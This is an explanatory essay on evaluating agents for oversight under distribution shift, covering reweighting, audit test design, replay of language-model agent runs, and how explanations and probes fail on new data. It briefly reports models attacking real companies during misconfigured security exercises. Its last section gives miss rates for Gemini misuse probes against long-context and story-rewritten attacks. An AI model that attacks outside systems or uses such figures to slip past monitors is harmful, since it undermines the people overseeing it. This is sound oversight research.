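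For normally distributed wobbles, each reading adds about 0.0097 nats to the divergence between the two surfaces. Over 20 seconds, the divergence reaches 1.9 nats at 10 readings a second and 19 nats at 100. More frequent readings therefore make the trajectory ratio harder to estimate. With continuous recording, an observer could work out the size of the wobble exactly, so no trajectory would be compatible with both surfaces.

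If the friction setting in a deterministic simulator changes, the same action in the same state leads to a slightly different next state, which had zero probability under the old setting. The ratio of transition probabilities is then useless at almost every step, and collecting more records from the old setting doesn't help.

The evaluator may still be able to correct the average reward. If the robot visits much the same range of states on both surfaces, a state-by-state ratio fitted to deployment samples can exist even when the trajectory ratio does not. The evaluator can also add noise to both sets of trajectories until they overlap, but the resulting ratio is for the noisy trajectories, not the original ones. With little noise the ratio remains extreme, and with a lot of noise the difference between the surfaces disappears. According to Chen and colleagues, the amount is still chosen by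 trial and error.

### Wrong models

The direct method uses a model instead of weights, so its errors can't be detected from the effective sample size or the mean weight. Chen and colleagues describe this as replacing a sampling problem with the problem of whether the model is correct. They recommend separate tests, such as comparing the model's predictions with held-out data.

Held-out data from the same log may not reveal errors in a model's value estimates. Suppose the log contains no example of the robot taking the ramp at normal speed, and the model predicts a value of 99.8 there when the true value is −100. The held-out records lack such an example too. If the evaluator refits the model on many random resamples of the log, the predictions may agree closely, because every resample lacks the same evidence.

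A doubly robust estimator can't fix this error. Where there are no recorded outcomes, it can't correct the model's prediction, so that prediction enters the final estimate unchanged. Correct weights are guaranteed to compensate for a wrong model only where the records have support.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose a human operator drove the robot on the ramp and could see whether the ramp was icy, but nobody logged the ice. The ramp was icy on half the visits. Crawling is worth 90 in either condition, while normal speed is worth 100 on a dry ramp and −100 on an icy one. The operator chose normal speed on 99 per cent of dry visits and 1 per cent of icy ones.

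In the log, the average outcome at normal speed is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = 98

which beats crawling. A policy that always used normal speed would actually earn 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. More data would only make the evaluator more confident in the figure of 98.

The usual checks would not reveal the error. Each action makes up half of the log, so the evaluator gives the normal-speed records a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0. The mean weight is 1 and the effective sample size is half the number of records. If the log had included the ice, the weight for normal speed on an icy ramp would have been 1/0.01 = 100, and the effective sample size about 2 per cent of the records. Leaving out the ice biases the estimate and also makes the overlap look much better than it is.

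Prado and colleagues' debt-collection simulation failed in the same way, with five estimators agreeing on a wrong answer. Guarantees for reweighted predictions depend on a similar assumption, that the distribution of outcomes for given inputs stays the same when the inputs shift. In Enabe and Provasi's tests, one of these guarantees held less often than it should have, and the shortfall closely tracked how far the distribution of outcomes had shifted.

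### Weights that hardly change a deep network

An evaluator may also use density ratios to train a model, for example by making each ramp record count 200 times when fitting action values. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that such weights affected what a deep network learned early in training, but that the effect faded as training went on. A large network can often fit every training example, and once it does, each example's loss is near zero, so multiplying it by 200 changes little. Some forms of regularisation, which discourage a perfect fit, restored part of the effect.

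Later theory gives a different reason why weights may be unnecessary. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that under covariate shift, a model flexible enough to approximate the true function everywhere can also predict well on the new distribution without weights, provided that very large density ratios are sufficiently rare. In their simulations, the unweighted model could even beat reweighted models that used the true ratio. Weights are most useful when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, so that fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse. A sufficiently flexible model faces less of this trade-off, and weights make its fit noisier.

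This result offers little reassurance about the ramp. When the density ratio has an upper limit, the expected squared error on the new distribution is at most that limit multiplied by the error on the old one, and for the robot the limit is 200. The result also applies to fitting a predictor, not to averaging its predictions. An evaluator who skipped the weights when computing expected stakes would get the training figure, 0.578.

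Weighting helps in some settings. Enabe and Provasi report fewer errors on the target data with their learned weights than with unweighted training. None of these results shows that weighting reliably improves a deep network's action values in a rare state, so an evaluator should measure the effect before relying on it.

### What the remedies cost

Truncation replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap itself. This limits the influence of any one record but biases the estimate. For the robot, with enough data to make chance variation negligible, the results are:

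| Cap on the weight | Estimated stakes | Effective sample size, as a share of all samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.46 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5.46 | 23% |
| 20 | 2.46 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 97% |

Lowering the cap improves the diagnostic but makes the estimate worse. At a cap of 4, the ramp's estimated stakes equal the crossing's, and at any lower cap the ramp no longer ranks first. The bias can disappear if the evaluator raises the cap as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Mehrabi and Wager that a truncated doubly robust estimator converges at the standard rate if the average squared ratio is finite, and more slowly otherwise.

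Stationary ratios, the state-by-state weights used in marginalised importance sampling, avoid multiplying ratios over a whole trajectory. They must still be finite, so they can't make up for a ramp that is missing from the records, and a state with a ratio of 200 still gets a weight of 200. They also discard information about how events are grouped into trips. If a robot is stuck 1 per cent of the time, it may get stuck briefly on every trip or for the whole of one trip in a hundred. Both patterns can produce the same occupancy, but an overseer may care a great deal about the difference. Chen and colleagues note that stationary ratios can't in general be used to calculate quantities such as the probability that an event happens within a fixed time.

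Partial identification reports every value that the data and the stated assumptions allow, rather than a single estimate. Suppose the old records contain no data from the ramp, the robot will spend 20 per cent of its time on the ramp, and engineers are sure that the action gap there is between 0 and 150. The expected stakes then lie between 0.46 and 0.46 + 0.2 × 150 = 30.46. More records from the corridor and crossing would make the 0.46 more precise, but the interval would still be 30 wide.

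The method also works for the unlogged ice. The log gives the average outcome at normal speed for the half of visits when the operator chose it. For the other half, the evaluator knows only that the outcome would have been between −100 and 100. The value of always using normal speed is therefore between

0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × (−100) = −1 and 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 100 = 99

The same calculation for crawling gives −5 to 95. Both intervals contain the true values, 0 and 90, but they overlap so much that the evaluator can't tell which policy is better. This result is less satisfying than the estimate of 98 but much less dangerous.

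Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals. Chen and colleagues describe work by Khan and colleagues, who assume that average outcomes change only gradually as circumstances change, and compute the tightest bounds this allows. That assumption is risky on a ramp, where a small drop in temperature can turn a wet surface into ice. Finding tight bounds for whole trajectories remains an open problem, since multiplying the bounds for single steps doesn't produce them.

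### Why rare, high-stakes states are the hardest

When the evaluator knows the true ratios and gaps, the standard error that a rare state contributes to the estimate is approximately

d_deploy(s) g(s) / √(n d_train(s))

The numerator is the state's expected stakes at deployment, and the quantity under the square root is the number of training samples the evaluator can expect from that state. The error is therefore largest for states that matter a lot after the shift but rarely occurred before it. With 1,000 training samples, the error is about 20 for the ramp, 0.03 for the crossing and less than 0.01 for the corridor. Reducing the ramp's error to a tenth of its expected stakes would take about 100 ramp samples, or 100,000 training samples in total.

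In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the action gap, which requires records of what happens after a bad action. These records are scarce when the stakes are high, because a well-trained agent avoids actions it has learned are disastrous and a careful operator prevents them. In an empty corridor, neither has much reason to avoid either speed, so the log is likely to contain both. If one training step in a thousand is on the ramp, and the robot moves at normal speed on one in a thousand of those, the log gains one such record per million training steps. Collecting 100 of them would take about 100 million steps.

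## Collecting new tests where the logs have too little data

A tester who can deliberately send the robot down the ramp doesn't have to wait 100 million steps. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding call a region that the target policy visits often but the logs rarely cover an "audit blind spot". Their method, CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design), keeps the old logs and adds a small number of new runs under a test policy designed to cover the blind spots.

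### Choosing the tests

Suppose there are n logged trajectories and B tests of the same length, and write α = B/(n + B) for the tests' share of the data. The combined data have the occupancy

q(s,a) = (1 − α) d_log(s,a) + α d_test(s,a)

CAD looks for the test policy that minimises

Ψ(q) = Σₛ,ₐ d_target(s,a)²/q(s,a)

Ψ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, so its minimum is 1, reached when the combined data match the target policy's occupancy exactly. Ψ is also the average squared density ratio, and in large samples its reciprocal is the effective sample size as a share of all samples. If the target policy visits a state-action pair, that pair's term goes to infinity as its share of the data goes to zero, so minimising Ψ favours tests in the blind spots. Li, Bi and Ding prove that, with accurate enough occupancy estimates, the mean squared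 error of marginalised importance sampling is at most a constant times Ψ/(n + B).

Take the delivery robot whose new policy swaps the time spent at the crossing (20 per cent) and on the icy ramp (0.1 per cent). Ignoring actions for simplicity, and with 1,000 logged trips:

| Added tests | Ψ | Effective sample size, as a share of all samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 2.5% |
| 100 trips with the new policy | 2.9 | 35% |
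| 100 trips split evenly between corridor and ramp | 1.7 | 59% |

Tests that began on the ramp and never left it would do better still, with a Ψ of 1.3, but the robot has to drive there. If it can enter the ramp only from the corridor and must return a step later, no test can spend more than half its time on the ramp. CAD includes such limits through a flow constraint. The test occupancy x(s,a) must satisfy the equation that adds up the ways of arriving in each state, with the same starting states and dynamics as in the logs. Every occupancy that satisfies the equation belongs to some policy, whose action probabilities are

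μ(a|s) = x(s,a)/Σₐ′ x(s,a′)

The tests can't bring Ψ down to 1 here, because they can't remove the old crossing records, which the new policy hardly needs.

The calculation requires the dynamics and the target policy's occupancy, and the logs contain little evidence about either in a blind spot. CAD therefore works in rounds:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions in all the data so far. If a state-action pair has no records, assume that every next state is equally likely.
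2. Use these probabilities to estimate the target policy's occupancy.
3. Find the test policy that minimises Ψ under the flow constraint.
4. Run it for a share of the test budget and add the results to the data.
5. After the last round, estimate the target policy's value by marginalised importance sampling on the logs and tests together.

Li, Bi and Ding used three rounds. More rounds give more chances to correct the design but leave fewer tests to learn from in each round.

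### Results in three environments

The first experiment used a grid of 15 squares in which a wall forces the agent to take a detour to the goal. The old policy mostly stayed on the left, whereas the target policy headed for the goal and had a true value of 3.016. With 500 logged trajectories, and averaged over 50 repetitions, the errors were:

| Data and method | Mean squared error | Its square root |
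| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs, per-decision importance sampling | 293.9 | 17.1 |
| Logs, doubly robust estimation | 6.88 | 2.6 |
| Logs, marginalised importance sampling | 5.67 | 2.4 |
| Logs and 20 random tests | 3.22 | 1.8 |
| Logs and 20 runs of the target policy | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| Logs and 20 CAD tests | 0.017 | 0.13 |

Always guessing zero, without using any data, would have given a mean squared error of 9.1, so the logs alone were of little use. Most of the improvement came from running the target policy, and CAD then halved the remaining error. The design matters most when there are few tests. With 100 logged trajectories and five tests, CAD's error was 0.085, while the target policy's was 0.744. With 200 logged trajectories and 100 tests, the target policy did slightly better, with an error of 0.006 compared with CAD's 0.008.

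In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the target policy sometimes fired a side engine close to the ground and drifted into positions that the logs hardly covered. The policy's true value was about 14. Marginalised importance sampling estimated it with a mean squared error of 121 from 1,000 logged landings and 156 from 5,000, so more of the same data didn't help. Adding 200 tests to the 5,000 landings reduced the mean squared error to 148 with random tests, 58 with the target policy and 20 with CAD. Even with CAD, the typical error was about 4.4, nearly a third of the true value.

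The third experiment evaluated a driving policy, using records of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The score was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. With 1,000 logged scenes, the root-mean-square error was 0.038 from the logs alone. Adding 50 tests lowered it to 0.023 with runs of the target policy and to 0.011 with CAD. Doubling the tests to 100 didn't reduce CAD's error. With 500 logged scenes and 100 tests, running the target policy gave about the same error as CAD.

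The driving records are real, but the tests ran in Waymax, a driving simulator, so the experiment shows only that CAD can estimate the policy's score in Waymax. The score also gives little weight to later events. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.9, a collision two seconds into a scene counts about 12 per cent as much as an immediate one.

### Tests in the wrong environment

CAD treats logs and tests as samples from one environment, with the same starting states, dynamics and rewards, and its estimate applies to that environment. If the ramp is icier at deployment than during the tests, the estimate still applies to the less icy ramp, however well the tests covered it.

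A milder problem arises when testers design the test policy in a simulator but run it in the real environment. The transition probabilities still cancel from the importance weights, so the estimate stays unbiased, but it may be much noisier than expected from the simulator. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the test policy whose estimate has the lowest variance under the worst dynamics in a set that the tester specifies. An optional penalty keeps these worst-case dynamics close to the simulator's. In the paper's experiments, the resulting tests were less sensitive to changed dynamics than those of earlier methods. The protection depends on the set, which may leave out a condition that matters, such as an icy ramp.

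### Visits and stakes

The formula for Ψ contains neither rewards nor action gaps. A blind spot therefore gets tests according to how often the target policy will visit it, even if the choice of action there matters little.

An overseer interested in expected stakes would distribute the tests differently. If N(s) is the number of tests in state s and σ(s) the noise in one measurement of the action gap there, the squared error of the total expected stakes is

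Σₛ d(s)² σ(s)²/N(s)

For a fixed number of tests, this is lowest when N(s) is proportional to d(s)σ(s), a classical result in survey sampling called Neyman allocation. If the noise is proportional to the size of the gap, tests should be allocated in proportion to expected stakes. Ignoring the old logs and the flow constraint, the ramp would then get nearly all the tests, even though the new policy spends only 20 per cent of its time there.

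Ψ also leaves out any action the target policy never takes, because d_target is zero for it, yet measuring an action gap requires records of those actions. One remedy would be to design the tests for a version of the policy that occasionally acts at random, so that every action has some weight.

A tester may also care more about finding failures than about averages. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) first summarises a policy's logged behaviour as a graph and uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a system obeys a formal rule, to look for violations. It then searches by simulation, starting from the riskiest recorded states and altering any that look too familiar. The search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, while the model checker found between 5 and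 11 in each environment. After a shield was added to override risky actions, the model checker found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task.

These counts don't measure how often the failures would happen. The algorithm records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, so some violations may not be real accidents. It also has no equivalent of the flow constraint, so some altered states may be ones the agent could never reach. The search is useful for finding candidates for closer tests, but its results are a poor basis for predicting losses.

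### Branching a language-model agent's run

With language-model agents, gaps in the logs can appear after a single step. Developers often save money by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, and some now switch models in the middle of a task. To evaluate a switch, they commonly look up what the other model did in its own logged run. This works for single questions, but in a longer task each action changes what the agent sees next, so the logged run may never contain the situation the new model would face.

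Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured the problem with about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The procedure was:

1. Let one model work on a problem until it stops.
2. Choose a branching point 30 or 70 per cent of the way through.
3. Start a fresh copy of the software environment and repeat the logged actions up to that point.
4. Give the other model the full message history and let it continue.
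5. As a control, do the same with the original model.

The control is necessary because a model's output may vary between runs even at settings meant to make it deterministic. The rebuilt environments closely matched the originals, and all but one of the 11,702 repeated actions gave the same return code as before.

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in 74 per cent of branches when the large model took over and 77 per cent when the small one did. For the controls, the figures were 35 and 6 per cent. Gonuguntla also measured how much of the remaining log was still valid, meaning that it came before the first difference:

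| Switch | Early switch | Early control | Late switch | Late control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small to large model | 3% | 27% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small model | 8% | 74% | 39% | 86% |

A replay-based evaluator would therefore judge more than 90 per cent of the decisions after an early switch in situations that never arose. The measure is strict because it compares the exact text of commands, and differently worded commands may do the same thing. But the final code changes predicted from the logs also differed greatly from the real ones, with an average similarity of 0.11 or less on a scale where 1 means identical text. Replay can be unreliable even without a switch, as is clear from the small model's low control figures.

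Gonuguntla used the new model's own logged run on each problem to predict whether the switch would succeed, then compared the predictions with the real outcomes. They agreed at least 96 per cent of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. Three switches succeeded, and Gonuguntla had predicted failure for all of them. The two switches that were predicted to succeed both failed. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, with three errors instead of five.

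Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the three successes came from only two software problems. The models were small (4 and 14 billion parameters), compressed to fit on one graphics card and limited to 50 steps, and they solved between 0 and 3 per cent of the problems on their own. More capable agents may diverge more or less than these did, but the direction of the result should still hold for them, because replay can't include the consequences of actions that nobody took.

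Importance sampling, the standard correction, is poorly suited to such long runs, and one model may assign almost no probability to the exact text that another would write. Branching avoids density ratios by observing outcomes directly. It can also measure stakes. Grushin and colleagues did something similar in simulations, using random actions instead of a second model. An overseer could branch a language-model agent's run at many points and see where a different choice changes the result. When success rates are near zero, as they are here, almost no branch would change the result.

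### Simulating the environment with a world model

Branching still needs live runs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, try to do without them by training a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. If the network wrote each response word by word, an early mistake could spoil the rest. They use a diffusion model instead, which starts from random noise and gradually turns all of it into a prediction. An evaluation goes as follows:

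1. Encode a logged starting observation as 64 numbers, and convert these into a form that the agent can read.
2. Let the agent choose an action.
3. Generate the next observation from the history and the action, in 50 steps of noise removal.
4. Predict the reward and whether the run has ended. If it hasn't, return to step 2.
5. Average the scores of at least 32 simulated runs.

They tested this on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping, and trained each world model on 256 to 744 logged runs by other agents. To get policies of varying quality, they made each agent take a random action 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was positive in all six configurations and averaged 0.82. The best of the older estimators, weighted importance sampling, averaged 0.48.

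That is a weak test, because agents usually get worse as they act more randomly. In the five configurations with a single agent, ranking the variants by their share of random actions, without a world model, gives an average correlation of 0.93 with the true order, compared with 0.82 for the world model. The world model's rankings also varied between random seeds. In one household configuration, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 over five seeds, and the reported 0.80 was reached only by averaging the estimates before ranking the variants.

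The estimated scores were far too high. In another household configuration, the agent that always acted at random never succeeded, but its estimated score was 0.541. The unaltered agent succeeded 15 per cent of the time and had an estimated score of 0.554. An overseer might use such scores to choose between agents, but not to decide whether an agent is good enough to deploy.

The method assumes that the world model is right about situations missing from the logs, instead of requiring overlapping action probabilities. If no logged agent ever deleted a file, the model has to extrapolate what the environment returns afterwards. Errors can also accumulate from step to step, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues give no limit on their total. An evaluator can't rely on the usual check of fit either, because they found no consistent relation between the model's errors on held-out data and the accuracy of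 its value estimates.

The method also nudges each simulated observation towards futures in which the agent's later actions would be likely. In a real environment, the next observation depends only on what has happened so far, so the nudge could make the simulation fit the agent's behaviour more closely than a real environment would. The nudge did seem to help with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single-seed comparison.

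Liu, Xiong and colleagues justify the nudge by multiplying the logged distribution of trajectories by the target policy's action probabilities. They state that with a perfect model, the product is the target policy's distribution. This isn't true in general, because the formula doesn't divide by the old policy's probabilities. If the old policy chose between two actions 80 to 20 and the target policy chooses them equally often, the product is still 80 to 20.

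They suggest using the simulation to narrow down the candidates, then running a few live tests on the best ones or those hardest to tell apart. This is a more sensible use of the method than replacing live tests altogether, since the live runs would also show where the world model is wrong.

### When the tests themselves are dangerous

Testing a dangerous state can cause the accident the test was meant to prevent, and the most informative tests can also be the most harmful. In the earlier single-decision example, the target policy takes the safe action, which has a reward of 1, 90 per cent of the time. If the other action now has a reward of −10, the test policy with the lowest variance still takes each action in proportion to π(a|s) × |r(s,a)|, which is 0.9 for the safe action and 1 for the harmful one. It would therefore take the harmful action 53 per cent of the time instead of 10 per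 cent, and the variance of the estimate from a single test would fall from 10.9 to 3.6.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a data centre's cooling system, which a test policy designed only for precision might overheat. They limit the test policy's expected cost to

E_test[cost] ≤ (1 + ε) E_target[cost]

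With ε = 0, the tests are no more dangerous on average than running the target policy. The target policy always meets this limit, so the best permitted test policy is at least as precise. In experiments with ε = 0, the test policies had both lower variance and lower safety cost than the target policy. But the limit can remove the whole advantage. In the two-action example, if only the harmful action has a safety cost, the best permitted test policy is the target policy itself.

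The limit is only as safe as the target policy, whose safety is still unknown. *SaVeR* (2024) instead requires the expected return during testing to stay close to that of a baseline policy, usually one already in service. This protects better against a bad new policy but may rule out the tests that would reveal its flaws. Chen, Liu and Zhang also learn their test policy from old data, so the expected costs are least certain in blind spots, where the limit matters most.

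Deployment involves the same danger as testing, with less supervision. A robot that is about to spend 20 per cent of its time on the ramp will meet the ice anyway, and a test can use a lower speed limit, an empty ramp and an operator with a stop button. This is a good reason to test when failures are recoverable and the tester can contain them. But containment can fail without the testers noticing, as it did in Anthropic's security exercises, where a misconfigured network let models attack real companies. Precautions can also change the dynamics, since a robot slides differently at half speed than at full speed.

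After a hundred independent ramp steps without an error, the error rate there could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That may be good enough if an error would only scratch a wheel. If a single error could kill someone, live tests can't show that the rate is acceptable without taking an unacceptable risk, and the overseer may have to keep the robot off the ramp.

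## How explanations depend on the training distribution

An overseer deciding whether to let the delivery robot onto the icy ramp may have an explanation as well as a value estimate. The explanation might be a summary of important states, a score for each input, a simplified version of the network or a detector that reads the network's internal activity. Researchers compute all of these from data, usually training data, so an explanation can be accurate for the states the agent used to encounter and wrong for the ones it will encounter, even if the agent hasn't changed.

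### Summaries of high-stakes states

A summary algorithm such as HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by how much the choice of action matters, but it can rank only the states that the agent visits in the trips it samples. Suppose one training trip in 1,000 includes the ramp and the algorithm picks its clips from 50 trips. The chance that none of them includes the ramp is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. If one trip in five includes the ramp, the chance is about one in 70,000. The policy and the gaps in value between actions are the same in both cases, but in the first case an overseer who watched the summary would probably never see the ramp.

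Keeping a fixed percentage of states makes the selection depend on the data in another way. Suppose an overseer reviews the 5 per cent of steps with the largest action gaps, and that the gaps vary a little within each kind of state. In training, this 5 per cent includes all the ramp steps (0.1 per cent of the total) and about a quarter of the crossing steps. At deployment, the ramp and the crossing each make up 20 per cent of steps, so the same action-gap cutoff selects about 25 per cent of all steps, five times as many as the overseer planned for. Raising the cutoff to select 5 per cent again would drop three-quarters of the ramp steps, although each has an action gap of about 100.

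### Shapley values and background data

Shapley values explain a single output by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's earnings among its players. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, give the value of input i, out of n inputs, as

φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

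The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the average change in the output when i is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the explainer fills the gaps from background data. The usual method takes the missing inputs from records chosen at random:

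v_off(S) = E_p(x′)[f(x_S, x′_rest)]

Frye and colleagues call this "off-manifold", because it can combine inputs that never occur together. Their alternative, the on-manifold version, uses only records that match the known inputs:

v_on(S) = E_p(x′|x_S)[f(x′)]

An input's Shapley value depends on the background data. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the value for a linear model with independent inputs as aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where aᵢ is the input's coefficient and μᵢ is its background mean. Suppose a model adds 100 to a danger score when there is ice, and the share of icy states in the background data rises from 0.1 to 20 per cent. The Shapley value of the ice input then falls from 99.9 to 80 on an icy ramp, and from −0.1 to −20 in a dry corridor.

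The data can also change which inputs rank as most important overall. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) simulates credit scores from a linear formula with four inputs. One input, credit history, is spread evenly between 0 and 50, and each unit adds 2.5 points to the score. Its Shapley values have an average size of 31.25, the second highest of the four. If all later applicants had histories between 20 and 30, the average would be 6.25, the lowest of the four, even though the formula would be the same.

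The choice between the two versions matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose a robot has an ice sensor and a thermometer. In training, the ground is icy exactly when the temperature is below freezing, which is half the time. The model outputs 1 if the sensor detects ice and 0 otherwise, and ignores the thermometer. On an icy ramp, the output is 0.5 on average with no inputs known and 1 with both known:

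| Version | Output from sensor alone | Output from thermometer alone | Credit to sensor | Credit to thermometer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-manifold | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On-manifold | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Frye and colleagues favour the on-manifold version because random filling produces cases such as an icy surface at 30 degrees, and a neural network's output for a case unlike anything in its training may be meaningless. They tested both versions on 10,000 synthetic records with 20 inputs each. One per cent of the records were outliers, in which the first five inputs broke the usual pattern. A detector found every outlier, but the off-manifold values failed to rank those five inputs highest in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The on-manifold values failed far less often at every noise level.

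Off-manifold values can also hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the off-manifold value for sex fell to zero in the copy. A model can keep its predictions while this value falls to zero by inferring sex from other inputs. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

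The on-manifold version also has a serious weakness for an overseer worried about a shift. Two models that agree on all realistic training inputs get identical explanations, however differently they behave elsewhere. In the sensor example, a model that used only the thermometer would also get a 0.25 to 0.25 split, even though the two models would disagree on a gritted ramp on a freezing day. Likewise, on-manifold values computed on game levels where the coin is always at the end would be the same for an agent that pursues the coin and one that runs to the end of the level.

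Off-manifold values would distinguish the two sensor models, because they include the models' responses to combinations missing from training. Those responses matter only if the combinations occur at deployment, so deployment data is the most relevant background, if the overseer has any. On-manifold values also need an estimate of which inputs occur together in each situation, and ten ramp steps out of 10,000 are too few for a good estimate.

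### Simplified models

Some explanations replace part of a network with something simpler that a person can study. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a replacement still matches the original when the inputs change (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*). They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, to predict which type should close next.

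This task has a known solution. The first layer of the network can work out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second can use the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second layer does this through attention. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position up to that point, and draws most information from the positions whose keys match the query best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer as follows:

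1. Collect the keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences. Each is a list of 32 numbers.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their size.
3. Keep only the first few directions and discard the rest.
4. Run the simplified model on new sequences and count how often it makes the same prediction as the original.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100 per cent of the time on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An overseer who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its cluster led to the same kind of gap between training patterns and new ones.

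The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the original needed for new patterns. A simplified version of the delivery robot's network could lose features in a similar way. Suppose one direction in the network has a value of 10 on the icy ramp and 0 elsewhere, while another is always either 1 or −1. In training, the ramp direction has a mean square of 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, compared with 1 for the other, so the decomposition ranks it lower and may discard it. At deployment, its mean square is 0.2 × 10² = 20, and the decomposition would rank it first.

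Another simplification made the model look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that attends only to the best-matching position. The simplified model matched the original closely on old and new patterns, but not on sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the simplified model slightly more accurate. This error is worse for an overseer than the other, because it could justify deploying a model in conditions it can't handle.

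Someone who checked the attention rule only on familiar depths would have trusted it too much, even though nobody fitted it to training data. Friedman and colleagues expect that refitting a simplification on the new data would help in some cases, but a feature that matters for generalisation may still account for too little variation to be kept.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models that they trained to predict the next character in Java functions. When they simplified one attention head (a unit that computes attention) at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. The models were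 still small by current standards, and the researchers think simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

### A theorem about weak spots

Li proves that if an explanation is systematically wrong in some region of the training data, some shift will expose the error. Let f_W be the true model and f_E the model implied by the explanation. For each case, let g be the loss of f_E minus the loss of f_W. Suppose that

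- on the training distribution P, the two models' average losses differ by at most ε₀, so E_P[g] ≥ −ε₀, and
- in some region A, the explanation is worse by at least δ on average, so E_P[g|A] ≥ δ.

Now move a weight λ, between 0 and 1, onto that region:

P̃ = (1 − λ)P + λP(·|A)

The explanation's average excess loss on the new distribution is

E_P̃[g] = (1 − λ)E_P[g] + λE_P[g|A] ≥ −(1 − λ)ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀

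For example, suppose one explanation of the delivery robot's environment is that speed never matters much, which is wrong only on the ramp. Each wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and each right one a loss of 0. In training, the explanation is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, so ε₀ = 0.001, and δ = 1. If λ = 0.2, the theorem guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.199. The actual figure is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008.

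The theorem shows that a damaging shift exists, but doesn't show that deployment will produce it. Deployment could instead shift towards the corridor, which would make the same explanation more accurate. The theorem also applies only to regions with nonzero probability in training, since P(·|A) is otherwise undefined. An explanation may be just as wrong on a ramp that the training data never included, but the theorem can't be used to show this.

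The theorem is weaker than Li's description of the true model as unchanged by the shift. If losses lie between 0 and B, it limits the change in the true model's average loss to λB, which is at least λδ. So the true model could also become much worse, though the explanation would still be worse by comparison.

Li's solution is to combine many explanations that fit about equally well, which can reduce errors they don't share. But the combined explanation is also a simplification, so the theorem applies to it too if it is systematically wrong in some region.

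### Probes and long prompts

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, for example to detect whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Such a request puts a language model in a high-stakes state, because a great deal depends on whether it complies. The developer chooses the probe's training examples.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by as much as a million tokens of computer code. They also had another model rewrite attacks as stories. The results were:

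| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-average attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
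| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
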